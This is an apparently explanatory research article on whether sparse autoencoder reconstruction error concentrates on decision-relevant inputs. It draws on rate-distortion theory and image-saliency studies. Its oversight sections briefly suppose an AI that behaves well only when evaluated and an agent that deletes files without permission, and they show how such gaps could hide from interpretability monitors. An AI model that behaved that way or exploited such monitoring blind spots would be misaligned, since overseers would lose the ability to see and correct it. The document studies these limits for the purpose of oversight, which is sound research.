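# Does the reconstruction error of sparse dictionaries concentrate on the inputs that matter most for decisions?

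## What is reconstruction error, and what would it mean for it to concentrate?

Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small companion network that researchers train to rewrite each list using a handful of active units, in the hope that each unit will match something a person can name, such as a city or a refusal. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original list and the rewritten one. Researchers mostly publish this error as one average over a large body of text or images, which doesn't show where it falls. It may be spread evenly, or it may concentrate on the few words or image regions that determine what the network does. The difference matters to people who use SAEs to check on AI systems.

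### From activations to latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vision transformer takes in an image as patches, which are small squares cut from it. For every token or patch, each layer of the network produces a vector called an activation. This vector has 768 numbers in the small language model GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. Later layers compute with these activations, and at the end a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

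An activation is hard to interpret one number at a time, because a single position in the vector often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If each input involves only a few of those features, its activation should be roughly a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and an SAE is designed to find that set.

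It works in three steps. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix of weights and adds an offset, which gives one score for each of the SAE's units, the latents. There are usually several times as many latents as numbers in the activation. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all the scores to zero. Finally the decoder, which holds one direction for each latent, multiplies every surviving score by its direction and adds up the results. The set of directions is the dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the whole procedure in two lines:

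$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of latent values, $\sigma$ is the sparsity rule, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, on average, over millions of activations:

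$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z)$$

The first term is the squared error, and $S$ is a penalty on using too many latents. Neither term depends on what the model does with the activation afterward, so a unit of squared error adds the same amount to the loss on a comma as on the word that determines the answer.

The number of latents active on an input is its L0, which researchers usually report as an average over a dataset. Sparsity rules differ in how they keep L0 low. Early SAEs penalized the sum of the latent values, which also shrinks the values of the latents that stay active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied TopK to language models. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error without a sparsity penalty. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own trained threshold, scores below it become zero, and the penalty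 applies directly to L0. BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, so if $k = 64$, a batch of two tokens might have 100 active latents on one and 28 on the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that after training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection so that an input's active latents don't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

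These may look like engineering details, but they bear on where the error can fall. Under TopK a dull token and a dense one get the same number of latents, and if the dense one needs more, the shortfall has to show up as error. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the opposite behavior as its selling point: complex samples get more latents, simple ones fewer. (In the vocabulary of data compression, the latents are a rough stand-in for rate, the length of the description, and the error is the distortion.)

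### How large the error is, and what the average hides

The reconstruction error on one input is a vector, and its size is that vector's squared length:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \|e\|^2 = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

To compare models whose activations differ in scale, researchers divide by the variance of the activations. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the dataset:

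$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Papers tend to report one minus FVU first, as "variance explained". Some compute it differently. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each dimension, which ignores any constant offset, while Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, divide by the squared length of the activations without subtracting the mean. Small differences between the values reported in different papers therefore mean little.

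Published error levels vary widely. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of nine language models and found FVUs from 0.04% to 6.7%. Cagnetta and Acevedo set aside a few oversized activations and measured unexplained shares below 30% at every layer of five models and below 20% at most layers. For image patches, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports errors between 3% and 21.5% across twelve vision encoders, with about 30 latents active per patch.

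Suppose ten tokens have activations with equal variance, and the dictionary leaves 5% of the variance unexplained on nine of them and 50% on the tenth. The average is (9 × 5 + 50) / 10 = 9.5%, so the dictionary "explains 90.5% of the variance", yet one token in ten holds 53% of all the error. Error concentrates when a small share of the inputs holds a much larger share of the total error, as it does here. The 90.5% figure doesn't reveal this, because it would be the same if every token had lost 9.5%.

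FVU gives more weight to inputs with larger activations, so assuming equal variance made it look more reliable than it is. If we add an eleventh token with a thousand times the variance of each of the other ten and reconstruct it perfectly, the FVU falls below 0.1%, even though the other ten are reconstructed no better than before.

Real networks contain such tokens. Delisle and Tan study "massive activations", extremely large values on a few tokens, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the nine models, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction ranged from 11% to 33%.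 The same pattern appears in DINOv2-base, a widely used vision transformer, where FVU for patches was 1.3% overall and 34% outside the dominant direction. A low overall FVU can therefore hide large errors on particular inputs, in particular directions, or both.

### Three ways to measure the error on one input

Finding which inputs have the most error requires choosing a measure, and three are in common use. The first is the absolute size of the error, $\|e\|^2$. The second divides that by the size of the activation, which gives the share of the activation that the dictionary missed. The third is the change in the model's output when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ and the rest of the model runs as usual.

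Absolute and relative error can rank inputs differently when some activations are very large. In Delisle and Tan's Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs, the mean squared error outside the dominant direction was about 21,000 on the 2% of tokens with the largest activations and about 1,170 on the rest. But every activation in the large group has a squared length above eight million, so the error is less than 0.3% of it. In GPT-2, even the absolute error was lower on the tokens with large activations (247) than on the ordinary ones (576). *Beyond Semantics* reports lower relative error on patches with unusually large activations than on patches as a whole in all twelve encoders. For DINOv2-L, the figures are 0.1% and 11.5%. A claim that error is "highest" on some kind of input means little unless its author says which measure it uses.

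One way to measure the effect on the output is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one twentieth gives 3.0. Delisle and Tan found that substituting the reconstruction in GPT-2 raised the average loss from 3.96 to 4.04 nats, which means the true next token typically got about 8% less probability.

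Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead compares the model's whole list of probabilities before and after the substitution. If $p$ is the original list and $q$ the new one, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the two lists of probabilities agree everywhere, so it can be positive even when cross-entropy does not change. Suppose the true next token keeps its probability of 0.6 while two wrong candidates swap theirs, 0.3 and 0.1. Cross-entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.22 nats. KL divergence is the more natural choice for an overseer who wants to know what the model was about to do rather than how well it predicts text.

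Neither has to follow the size of the error. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Gemma-2-9B had an FVU 180 times that of their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, yet substitution raised Gemma's loss less, by 0.08 nats against 0.12. These are different models, so the comparison is loose. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) doubled the target L0 from 80 to 160 on a single model, Qwen3-1.7B. Variance explained changed little, while the loss after substitution generally improved. This may be partly because some directions matter more than others. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) discuss a region of activation space that accounts for much of an activation's length but has little direct effect on the next token. Error confined to that region could be large and barely change which token the model favors,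 although Sun and colleagues also found latents there that regulate how confident the prediction is.

### Inputs that are rich, striking or decisive

"The inputs that matter" is as ambiguous as "the most error". For example, a model that has read "The keys to the RED cabinet in Szombathely" must choose between "is" and "are".

The Hungarian town, Szombathely, is the information-rich part. An input is information-rich if it takes many bits, or many latents, to describe, and a rare name takes many bits because hardly anything before it made it likely. (A token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits, and a token with a probability of one half takes one bit.) The capitals make "RED" salient, meaning that it draws a reader's attention, but it is a short and common word. The word "keys" is neither rare nor striking, but it is decision-relevant because changing it to "key"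 changes the right verb from "are" to "is". Replacing Szombathely with Paris, or putting "red" in lower case, leaves the verb as it was.

Delisle and Tan built a test on the same grammatical fact, using 32,000 prompts in which changing the subject calls for a different verb and changing another noun does not. A token or region is decision-relevant in this sense if removing or altering it changes the model's output or an overseer's verdict on that output. Relevance therefore depends on the decision as well as the input. If the question were which country the cabinet is in, "Szombathely" would be decisive instead of "keys". Inputs will often be both rich and decisive, but how often has to be measured.

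### Why an overseer should care

Barez and colleagues point out that safety training and adversarial testing are not robust to a model that behaves well only because it is being evaluated, and this is a large part of the case for looking inside. An overseer who looks inside through a dictionary sees the latents, but the model computes with the full activation, including the part the dictionary missed. Researchers call that part the error term when they treat it as a piece of the computation in its own right. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original, and they argue that SAEs are most useful when an investigator does not know in advance which concept to look for. Gaps are also hardest to notice then, because nobody is checking for the missing concept. The overseer can tolerate error that is small and evenly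 spread. But if the error is concentrated on the tenth token in the example above, and that is where an AI agent settles whether to ask permission or go ahead without it, "90.5% explained" gives the overseer little reassurance.

Whether this worry is justified depends on four claims, which are easy to run together:

1. Error is uneven: some inputs have much more of it than others.
2. Error is highest on information-rich inputs.
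3. Error is highest on decision-relevant inputs.
4. The error carries what an overseer needs to know.

None of them implies the next. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. These were the tokens with massive activations, namely the first token of each text and sometimes one more, often a digit. Delisle and Tan cite evidence that such values can be mostly independent of the input, so this unevenness has no obvious link to rich content. Position in the text can also make error uneven. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage because earlier work had found early tokens easier to reconstruct.

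Even if error concentrates on rich inputs, it may not concentrate on decisive ones when the two differ, as they do in the sentence about the keys. A large error on a decisive token may also be harmless. The latents for "keys" could encode the plural well while the error contains only the word's position in the sentence. The error could also be small but contain the plural.

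## What does rate-distortion theory predict about where the error falls?

An SAE is a lossy code that gives up some accuracy for a shorter description. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest error such a code can have for a description of a given length, and shows which parts of the data the best code keeps. For squared error, the best code leaves more error on inputs with many parts and drops parts that are weak or rare. The theory predicts more error on the inputs that matter for decisions only if those inputs are also complex or unusual.

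### The smallest rate for a given distortion

The theory starts with a source that produces symbols at random, an encoder that turns them into bits, and a decoder that turns the bits back into approximations. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, define a distortion measure $d(x, \hat{x})$ as the cost of representing $x$ by $\hat{x}$. Whoever designs the code chooses that cost. For continuous quantities the most popular choice is squared error, partly because it is simple. The rate-distortion function is then

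$$R(D) = \min_{\text{average distortion}\,\le\,D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $\hat{X}$ carries about $X$. $R(D)$ is the smallest value of $I(X;\hat{X})$ among all ways of producing $\hat{X}$ from $X$ that keep the average distortion within $D$. Shannon proved that no code with fewer than $R(D)$ bits per symbol can keep the average distortion within $D$, and that codes working on long enough blocks of symbols can come arbitrarily close to $R(D)$.

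The limit $D$ applies to the average error over symbols, so a code can be optimal in Shannon's sense and still leave a very large error on some symbols, provided they are few enough. Cover and Thomas remark that one might prefer to limit the largest error on any single symbol, but their derivation does not directly address that case.

For a Gaussian source (one that follows a bell curve) with variance $\sigma^2$, squared error gives

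$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } D \le \sigma^2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad D(R) = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}$$

With no bits, the decoder can only output the mean, and the expected error is the full variance. Each additional bit per number cuts the minimum error to a quarter of its previous value. Reaching this minimum requires encoding numbers together in long blocks. A code that uses one bit for each number separately, to record whether it is above or below the mean, leaves an error of about $0.36\,\sigma^2$, whereas the theoretical minimum is $0.25\,\sigma^2$.

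### Strong components first

An activation has many components, and a code has to divide its bits among them. Suppose there are four independent Gaussian components with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and three bits to spend. Each bit removes three quarters of a component's remaining error, so the next bit should always go to the component with the most error left. The first bit cuts the largest component's error from 16 to 4. Two components now have an error of 4, so each gets one of the remaining bits and drops to 1.

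| Variance | Bits | Error left | Share of the component lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

Cover and Thomas prove the general rule, which goes by the name of reverse water-filling. Choose a water level $\theta$ to fit the number of bits available. A component whose variance is above $\theta$ gets $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma_i^2/\theta)$ bits and keeps an error of exactly $\theta$. A component whose variance is at or below $\theta$ gets nothing and keeps its whole variance as error:

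$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2)$$

In the example, $\theta = 1$ and the total error is 3.25 out of a total variance of 21.25, so the code explains about 85% of the variance. The three largest components have the same absolute error. The component with variance 0.25 has the smallest error, even though the code has lost it entirely.

This matters if a decision depends on the weakest component. Suppose the network approves a request when that component is positive and refuses it when it is negative. The reconstruction then contains no information about the decision. Moving one bit from the strongest component to the weakest would reduce the error on the weakest by 0.19 but raise the error on the strongest by 3, so no code that minimizes squared error would do it. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) explains that high-variance components get more bits because they affect the total distortion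 more.

### From components to whole inputs

The reverse water-filling described so far applies to directions within one activation, but an overseer wants to know which tokens or image patches have the most error. The same mathematics extends to that question if each input belongs to one of several types. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (Wang and Gündüz, 2026) studies sources in which each type has its own Gaussian distribution. When the encoder and decoder both know the type, the best code uses the same water level for every type. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (Sinha, Rao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of solution for the regions of a scientific data field, such as the output of a physical simulation, where some regions vary much more than others.

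An example with two equally frequent types of input shows what a common water level implies. Plain inputs have component variances of 4, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and detailed inputs have variances of 16, 16, 4 and 4. With a water level of 1, the code uses 1 bit for a plain input and 6 for a detailed one, an average of 3.5. The second row below shows the lowest error a code can reach if it must use 3.5 bits for every input.

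| Code | Bits, plain | Error, plain | Bits, detailed | Error, detailed | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common water level | 1 | 1.75 | 6 | 4 | 2.88 |
| Same bits for every input | 3.5 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 9.51 | 5.05 |

Under the fixed allowance, a detailed input has sixteen times the error of a plain one. Letting the allowance vary cuts that ratio to 2.3 and nearly halves the average error. The best code, which uses a common water level, still leaves more absolute error on detailed inputs because more of their components reach that level. Relative error is higher on plain inputs, which lose 37% of their variance under this code, while detailed inputs lose 10%. Whether the theory predicts more error on detailed inputs therefore depends on the measure, even in a case where every quantity is known exactly. With enough bits, the water level falls below the smallest variance of either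 type, and the difference in absolute error disappears because every component of every input has the same error.

An encoder usually has to convey the type as well. Wang and Gündüz bound the extra rate by the information the input carries about its type, which is at most one bit for two equally common types.

Richness here means the number of directions whose variance is above the water level, not the activation's length. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied are large but not rich, since nearly all of their variance lies in a single direction. If a component's variance is already above the water level, multiplying it by a thousand requires about five more bits and does not increase the component's error.

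### Counting latents instead of bits

An SAE uses latents where Shannon's codes use bits, but a similar contrast appears. For example, one input might contain 2 concepts and another 10. If each concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, all these vectors are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has a latent for every concept, then each concept missing from the reconstruction adds exactly 1 to the squared error.

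If each input may use up to 6 latents, the simple input needs only 2 and its error is 0. The code can represent only 6 of the complex input's 10 concepts, leaving that input with an error of 4. The complex input cannot use the 4 latents that the simple input leaves unused. If the two inputs instead share a pool of 12 latents, the code can represent both exactly. TopK corresponds to the fixed limit, and SAEs such as BatchTopK are practical versions of the shared pool.

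When the pool is too small to cover every concept, the error can fall on either input. With 8 latents for 12 equally strong concepts, the total error is 4 whichever concepts the code omits. If it omits them at random, each input loses a third of its concepts on average, so the expected error is 0.67 on the simple input and 3.33 on the complex one. As in the Gaussian example, a flexible budget reduces the complex input's absolute error but leaves it above the simple input's. Fixed-rate codes concentrate error on complex inputs far more strongly.

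### Sparse autoencoders as codes

How closely do latents correspond to bits? Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, answer by imagining that someone wants to send activations to a friend. For each activation, the sender lists the active latents and their values. The friend also needs the decoder, but the sender passes it on only once, so its cost becomes negligible over a large number of activations. Naming one latent out of a dictionary of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits, and its value takes another $B$ bits, so the description length is at most about

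$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

For a published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active on average, and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. (The comparison flatters the SAE somewhat, since its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance and the direct method loses nothing beyond rounding.)

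A dictionary that uses fewer active latents can still need a longer description. A dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active latent per activation, but identifying that latent would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula yields about 2,006. They propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description among those that meet a given error tolerance, because fewer active latents don't guarantee a shorter description. They call this approach MDL-SAEs, after the statistical principle of minimum description length. For a dictionary of fixed size, however, L0 is a reasonable measure of rate. In the GPT-2 example, each additional active latent adds about 22 bits, so a TopK SAE with this dictionary describes every token in the same number of bits, whereas BatchTopK might use 600 bits for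 one token and 2,200 for another.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, turn the analogy into exact results by making strong assumptions:

- Every activation is a sum of concept directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and each concept is either fully present or absent.
- The SAE has no offsets.
- When each latent stands for a single concept, the encoder and the decoder use the same directions. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this costs nothing.
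- Every latent's direction is a sum of whole concepts, so a reconstruction amounts to a set of concepts.

They call an SAE monosemantic if each latent stands for one concept, and polysemantic if some latents mix several. Let $S$ be the set of concepts present in an input and $\hat{S}$ the set in its reconstruction. A monosemantic SAE that never adds a concept that is absent has an error of 1 for every concept it misses and 0 for every concept it includes. Therefore

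$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = |S| - |\hat{S}|$$

and, averaging over inputs,

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,|S|$$

Distortion plus rate equals the expected number of active concepts, so using one more latent per input, on average, lowers the average error by one. In the example with 2 and 10 concepts, the average number of concepts is 6, so distortion and rate add up to 6 for both the fixed allowance and the pool. The fixed allowance uses 4 latents on average and leaves an average error of 2, while the pool uses 6 and leaves no error.

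The averaged identity gives no indication of where the error falls, but the version for a single input does. Suppose the dictionary is complete and the SAE may use at most $k$ latents. The smallest possible error on an input with $n$ concepts is then

$$\max(0,\; n - k)$$

The error is zero for inputs with at most $k$ concepts and grows by one with each additional concept. With $k = 6$, an input with 7 concepts has an error of 1, or 14% of its squared length, and an input with 60 has an error of 54, or 90%. The average error can therefore be modest even if the SAE barely represents a minority of complex inputs, because most inputs can have no error. Within the model, this pattern is a theorem for monosemantic SAEs, but polysemantic SAEs can partly avoid it.

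### Rare concepts and unusual combinations

So far the dictionary has contained every concept. If it has room for only some of them, each one it leaves out adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs. Mencattini and colleagues show that the average error is then at least the sum of the omitted concepts' probabilities:

$$D \;\ge \sum_{\ell \,\notin\, \text{dictionary}} P(c_\ell = 1)$$

where $c_\ell = 1$ means that concept $\ell$ is present. If the number of active latents is not the constraint, the way to make this sum as small as possible is to leave out the rarest concepts. The effect on the average can be tiny. Suppose the training data contain six concepts per token on average, and the dictionary omits a thousand concepts, each of which occurs once in 100,000 tokens. The average error rises by 0.01, less than 0.2% of the average squared length. But on every token where one of these concepts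 does occur, the dictionary misses it completely, and it misses it however large the latent budget is. Variable-rate codes help with complex inputs and do nothing for missing concepts.

"Rare" here means rare in the SAE's training data. A concept that is common in an AI agent's daily work would still count as rare if it were nearly absent from the web text used to train the SAE.

Polysemantic latents create a different weak spot. If two concepts nearly always occur together, an SAE can reconstruct the pair with one latent instead of two. Mencattini and colleagues prove that whenever the best SAE at a given rate mixes concepts, a monosemantic SAE can match its error only by using more latents, which they call a "rate tax". They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and found that requiring purer latents raised the rate, the distortion or both. Twenty directions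 cannot all be at right angles in six dimensions, so the tradeoff also appears outside the orthogonal case, for which they prove the exact formulas.

For an SAE that mixes concepts, the error on an input is the number of concepts missed plus the number falsely added:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = |S| + |\hat{S}| - 2\,|S \cap \hat{S}|$$

They work through the case of three concepts and a dictionary with two latents. When both latents may be active at once, their result implies that merging the rarest concept with another is better than leaving it out if the other concept occurs more often with the rarest one than without it.

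Suppose the concepts "deletes a file" and "has the user's permission" appear together on 5% of inputs, permission appears without deletion on 3%, and deletion appears without permission on 0.1%. A third concept, more common than either, has its own latent. Omitting deletion would give an average squared error of 0.051, while merging it with permission in one latent gives 0.031, so minimizing the average error favors merging. When a file is deleted without permission, the reconstruction omits the deletion if the merged latent stays inactive, and includes a permission that nobody gave if it fires. Both outcomes have a squared error of exactly 1 and are too rare to affect the average much, but the second would mislead an overseer far more.

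An input's complexity therefore depends partly on how often its concepts occur together. An input with many concepts does not necessarily contain much information. Ten concepts that usually occur together might need only a few latents and could be easier to represent than two that rarely do.

### Errors weighted by what depends on them

Squared error doesn't depend on whether the network uses the missing part. Cover and Thomas describe a similar problem in speech coding, where a recording and a slightly delayed copy sound almost identical but can differ greatly in squared error. A small squared error can also make a large difference, as it did with the weak component that determined whether the network approved a request.

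Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe the mismatch as two nested compression problems. A network layer has limited width and must preserve whatever the task requires, so its distortion is a loss in task performance. The SAE then compresses that layer, and its distortion is squared error. They warn that a latent's size may not reflect its importance if the reconstruction "preserves irrelevant details while missing computational essentials."

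Rate-distortion theory also allows measures of error other than squared error. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources*, consider a source with a hidden state and a visible observation, such as the words someone speaks and the sound wave that carries them. The encoder receives only the sound, and the decoder has to recover both, each with its own distortion measure. Liu and colleagues prove that a code that already makes the best use of its bits can reduce the error on the words only by increasing the error on the sound. In an SAE, the activation corresponds to the sound, and the decision that the network computes from it corresponds to the words.

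In one Gaussian case, the solution that Liu and colleagues derive is a weighted form of reverse water-filling. The simplest version multiplies each component's squared error by a weight $w_i$ that expresses how much depends on it. The best code then treats a component as if its variance were $w_i\sigma_i^2$, and its error becomes

$$D_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\theta}{w_i},\; \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The components in the earlier example have variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. If the weakest one gets a weight of 32 because the decision depends on it, the water level that uses up the same three-bit budget becomes 2.

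| Variance | Weight | Bits, unweighted code | Error, unweighted code | Bits, weighted code | Error, weighted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 |

The decisive component now gets one bit, and its error falls to a quarter of its previous value. The ordinary squared error rises from 3.25 to 5.06, so the variance explained, which is the score researchers usually publish, drops from 85% to 76% even though the code preserves the decision better. Weights can apply to whole inputs in the same way. Giving one type of input a weight of 4 lowers its water level to a quarter of the level for the others.

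Someone has to choose the weights, which is difficult when the future uses of a description are unknown. *Rate-Distortion Theory in Coding for Machines and its Application* (2023) treats the easier case, in which the decoder only has to perform a known task, such as detecting objects, not rebuild the image. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) defines distortion as the worst loss of predictive performance over a whole set of tasks. Because the encoder will rarely have access to all of them, the paper assumes that the tasks share certain invariances, meaning that some changes to the input leave every answer the same.

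The difficulty is greater for an overseer, because somebody who could list every decision-relevant direction in advance would have less need of a dictionary. Errors could instead be weighted by their effect on the model's own output, which does not require such a list. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for this weighting when they let the sender set the error tolerance by the change in cross-entropy loss. It would protect whatever affects the next token, but would give less protection to information that the model holds for later, or that matters to the overseer without changing the output at that point.

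### What carries over to real dictionaries

The Gaussian results apply to the best possible code for long blocks of data from a source with a known distribution. An SAE encodes each activation separately, with one matrix multiplication and a sparsity rule, and neural activations need not beGaussian. The SAE's error can therefore exceed the theoretical minimum and fall where the theory would not predict. For example, the encoder might fail to activate the right latent even when the dictionary contains it.

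The exact formulas of Mencattini and colleagues have a different problem, which is that a dictionary of 25,000 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions cannot have all of them at right angles. When directions overlap, other latents may reconstruct part of a missing concept or interfere with one that is present. Concepts also differ in strength, so a TopK SAE will tend to lose the weak ones first, and error need not grow by one per concept. Mencattini and colleagues describe their theorems as principles governing optimal codes, not as exact descriptions of real SAEs.

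The predictions that a fixed budget pushes error onto complex inputs and that a flexible budget reduces that error apply to real SAEs only by analogy, though the analogy is plausible. The argument about rare concepts should carry over more reliably, because it depends mainly on training minimizing an average. Whatever the geometry, a concept that seldom occurs has little effect on that average, so using part of a limited dictionary to represent it does little to reduce the average.

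No theorem connects error to decision relevance when the distortion measure is squared error. In the sentence about the keys to the cabinet, the decisive word is short and common, so the theory gives no reason to expect a large error on it. An agent's choice to act without permission may be both decisive and rare in the training data, so the theory suggests a large error there. Only measurements on real networks can establish how often decisive inputs are also complex or unusual.

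## Do image autoencoders make their largest errors in the regions that matter?

Existing experiments suggest that they do, somewhat. Since at least 2005, researchers have assumed that people tend to look at the regions of a photograph that are hard to predict or reconstruct, and maps of these regions predict human gaze better than chance. The link to decisions is weaker. In the most direct test, a classifier that received only the hard-to-reconstruct half of each image was about one percentage point more accurate than one that received the easy half. Other experiments suggest that much of the information lost in encoding is fine detail spread across the whole image. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of an SAE's error across an image's patches with what the model's decision depends on.

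### Surprise as a predictor of gaze

In a photograph of a beach, most patches of sand look like their neighbors, and a person lying on the sand does not. Bruce and Tsotsos (2005), in *Saliency Based on Information Maximization*, proposed that people look at the person because that region is improbable given the rest of the picture. They defined a region's saliency as its self-information:

$$-\log p(\text{region} \mid \text{rest of the image})$$

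To estimate this probability, Bruce and Tsotsos first learned a set of small filters from 3,600 natural photographs using independent component analysis, which makes the filters' responses as statistically independent as possible. For a new image, they counted how often each filter gives each response across the picture. Because the responses are roughly independent, multiplying the probabilities of a region's responses gives the probability of the whole region. They compared the resulting maps with the recorded gaze of 20 people looking at 120 photographs.

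In *SUN*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2008) also used self-information but learned the probabilities beforehand from a large collection of natural images. In a photograph of a hundred zebras, no zebra is surprising by Bruce and Tsotsos's definition because the rest of the picture is full of stripes, but every zebra is surprising in *SUN* because stripes like these are rare in photographs generally.

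SUN also covers the case of a person who is looking for something. If $F$ stands for a region's features, the full formula is

$$\log(\text{saliency}) = -\log p(F) + \log p(F \mid \text{target}) + \log p(\text{target} \mid \text{location})$$

The first term is large for rare features, the second for features that the target tends to have, and the third for places where the target tends to be. Someone looking for a green hose on a lawn needs the second and third terms, because green is the most common color in view. Without a target, only the first term remains, and researchers usually test this version. It measures how much information a region contains, but the region's relevance to a decision depends on the other two terms.

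Neither method reconstructs anything, so the connection with reconstruction error is indirect. A dictionary of limited size has the lowest average error when it leaves out rare features, so surprising regions should also be the ones it reconstructs badly.

*Saliency Detection via Dense and Sparse Reconstruction* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2013) uses reconstruction error to find salient objects. The method divides an image into small segments of similar color and takes the segments along the border as samples of the background. It then rebuilds every other segment from these samples in two ways. The dense version uses the main directions of variation among the border segments, and the sparse version adds up a few of the border segments. The method marks a salient object where both versions rebuild the image poorly. Li and colleagues compared the resulting maps with objects that people had labelled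 by hand, using precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the object) and recall (the share of the object's pixels that the map marks). The method compared well with 17 others.

This success is weaker evidence than it looks because the method's dictionary contains only background, so it is designed to make large errors on the object. An SAE trains on whole images, including the objects, so one trained mostly on portraits might well reconstruct faces best.

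Kato and Harada (2015), in *Visual Language Modeling on CNN Image Representations*, measured error on a neural network's internal features instead of on pixels, which is closer to the situation of an SAE. They trained a recurrent network to move along each row and column of the feature map, in both directions, and predict the next feature vector from the ones before it. They then added the squared prediction errors over the four directions to make an error map. Errors at later layers, which respond more to objects and less to edges, matched gaze better than errors at early layers. Their method had an especially large advantage over other methods on cartoons and pictures of people, and almost none on abstract patterns.

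### The middle of the picture

People's tendency to look at the middle of photographs complicates all of these comparisons with gaze. A map that marks the middle of every picture matches gaze quite well without using the picture at all. The tendency arises partly because photographers put their subjects in the middle, but Tatler (2007), in *The central fixation bias in scene viewing*, found that viewers favored the center even when the visual features of a scene lay mostly toward its edges.

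The usual score for a saliency map is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the map has a higher value at a point where somebody looked than at a point where nobody did. A useless map scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) report in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that on a benchmark of 300 photographs, a map that marks the center of the image scores 0.78, and a map of where one other person looked scores only slightly higher, at 0.80.

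Shuffled AUC corrects for this by changing the second point. Instead of any point that nobody looked at, it uses a point where people looked in a different photograph. Those points also cluster in the middle, so marking the middle no longer helps, and the center map falls to 0.51 on the same benchmark. Jia and Bruce (2020), in *Revisiting Saliency Metrics*, scored several methods on Bruce and Tsotsos's photographs, and the center map's place in the ranking depends on the measure:

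| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Farthest-neighbor AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center of the image | 0.802 | 0.515 | 0.607 |
| Bruce and Tsotsos | 0.725 | 0.659 | 0.725 |
| SUN | 0.665 | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Network trained on human gaze | 0.856 | 0.717 | 0.817 |

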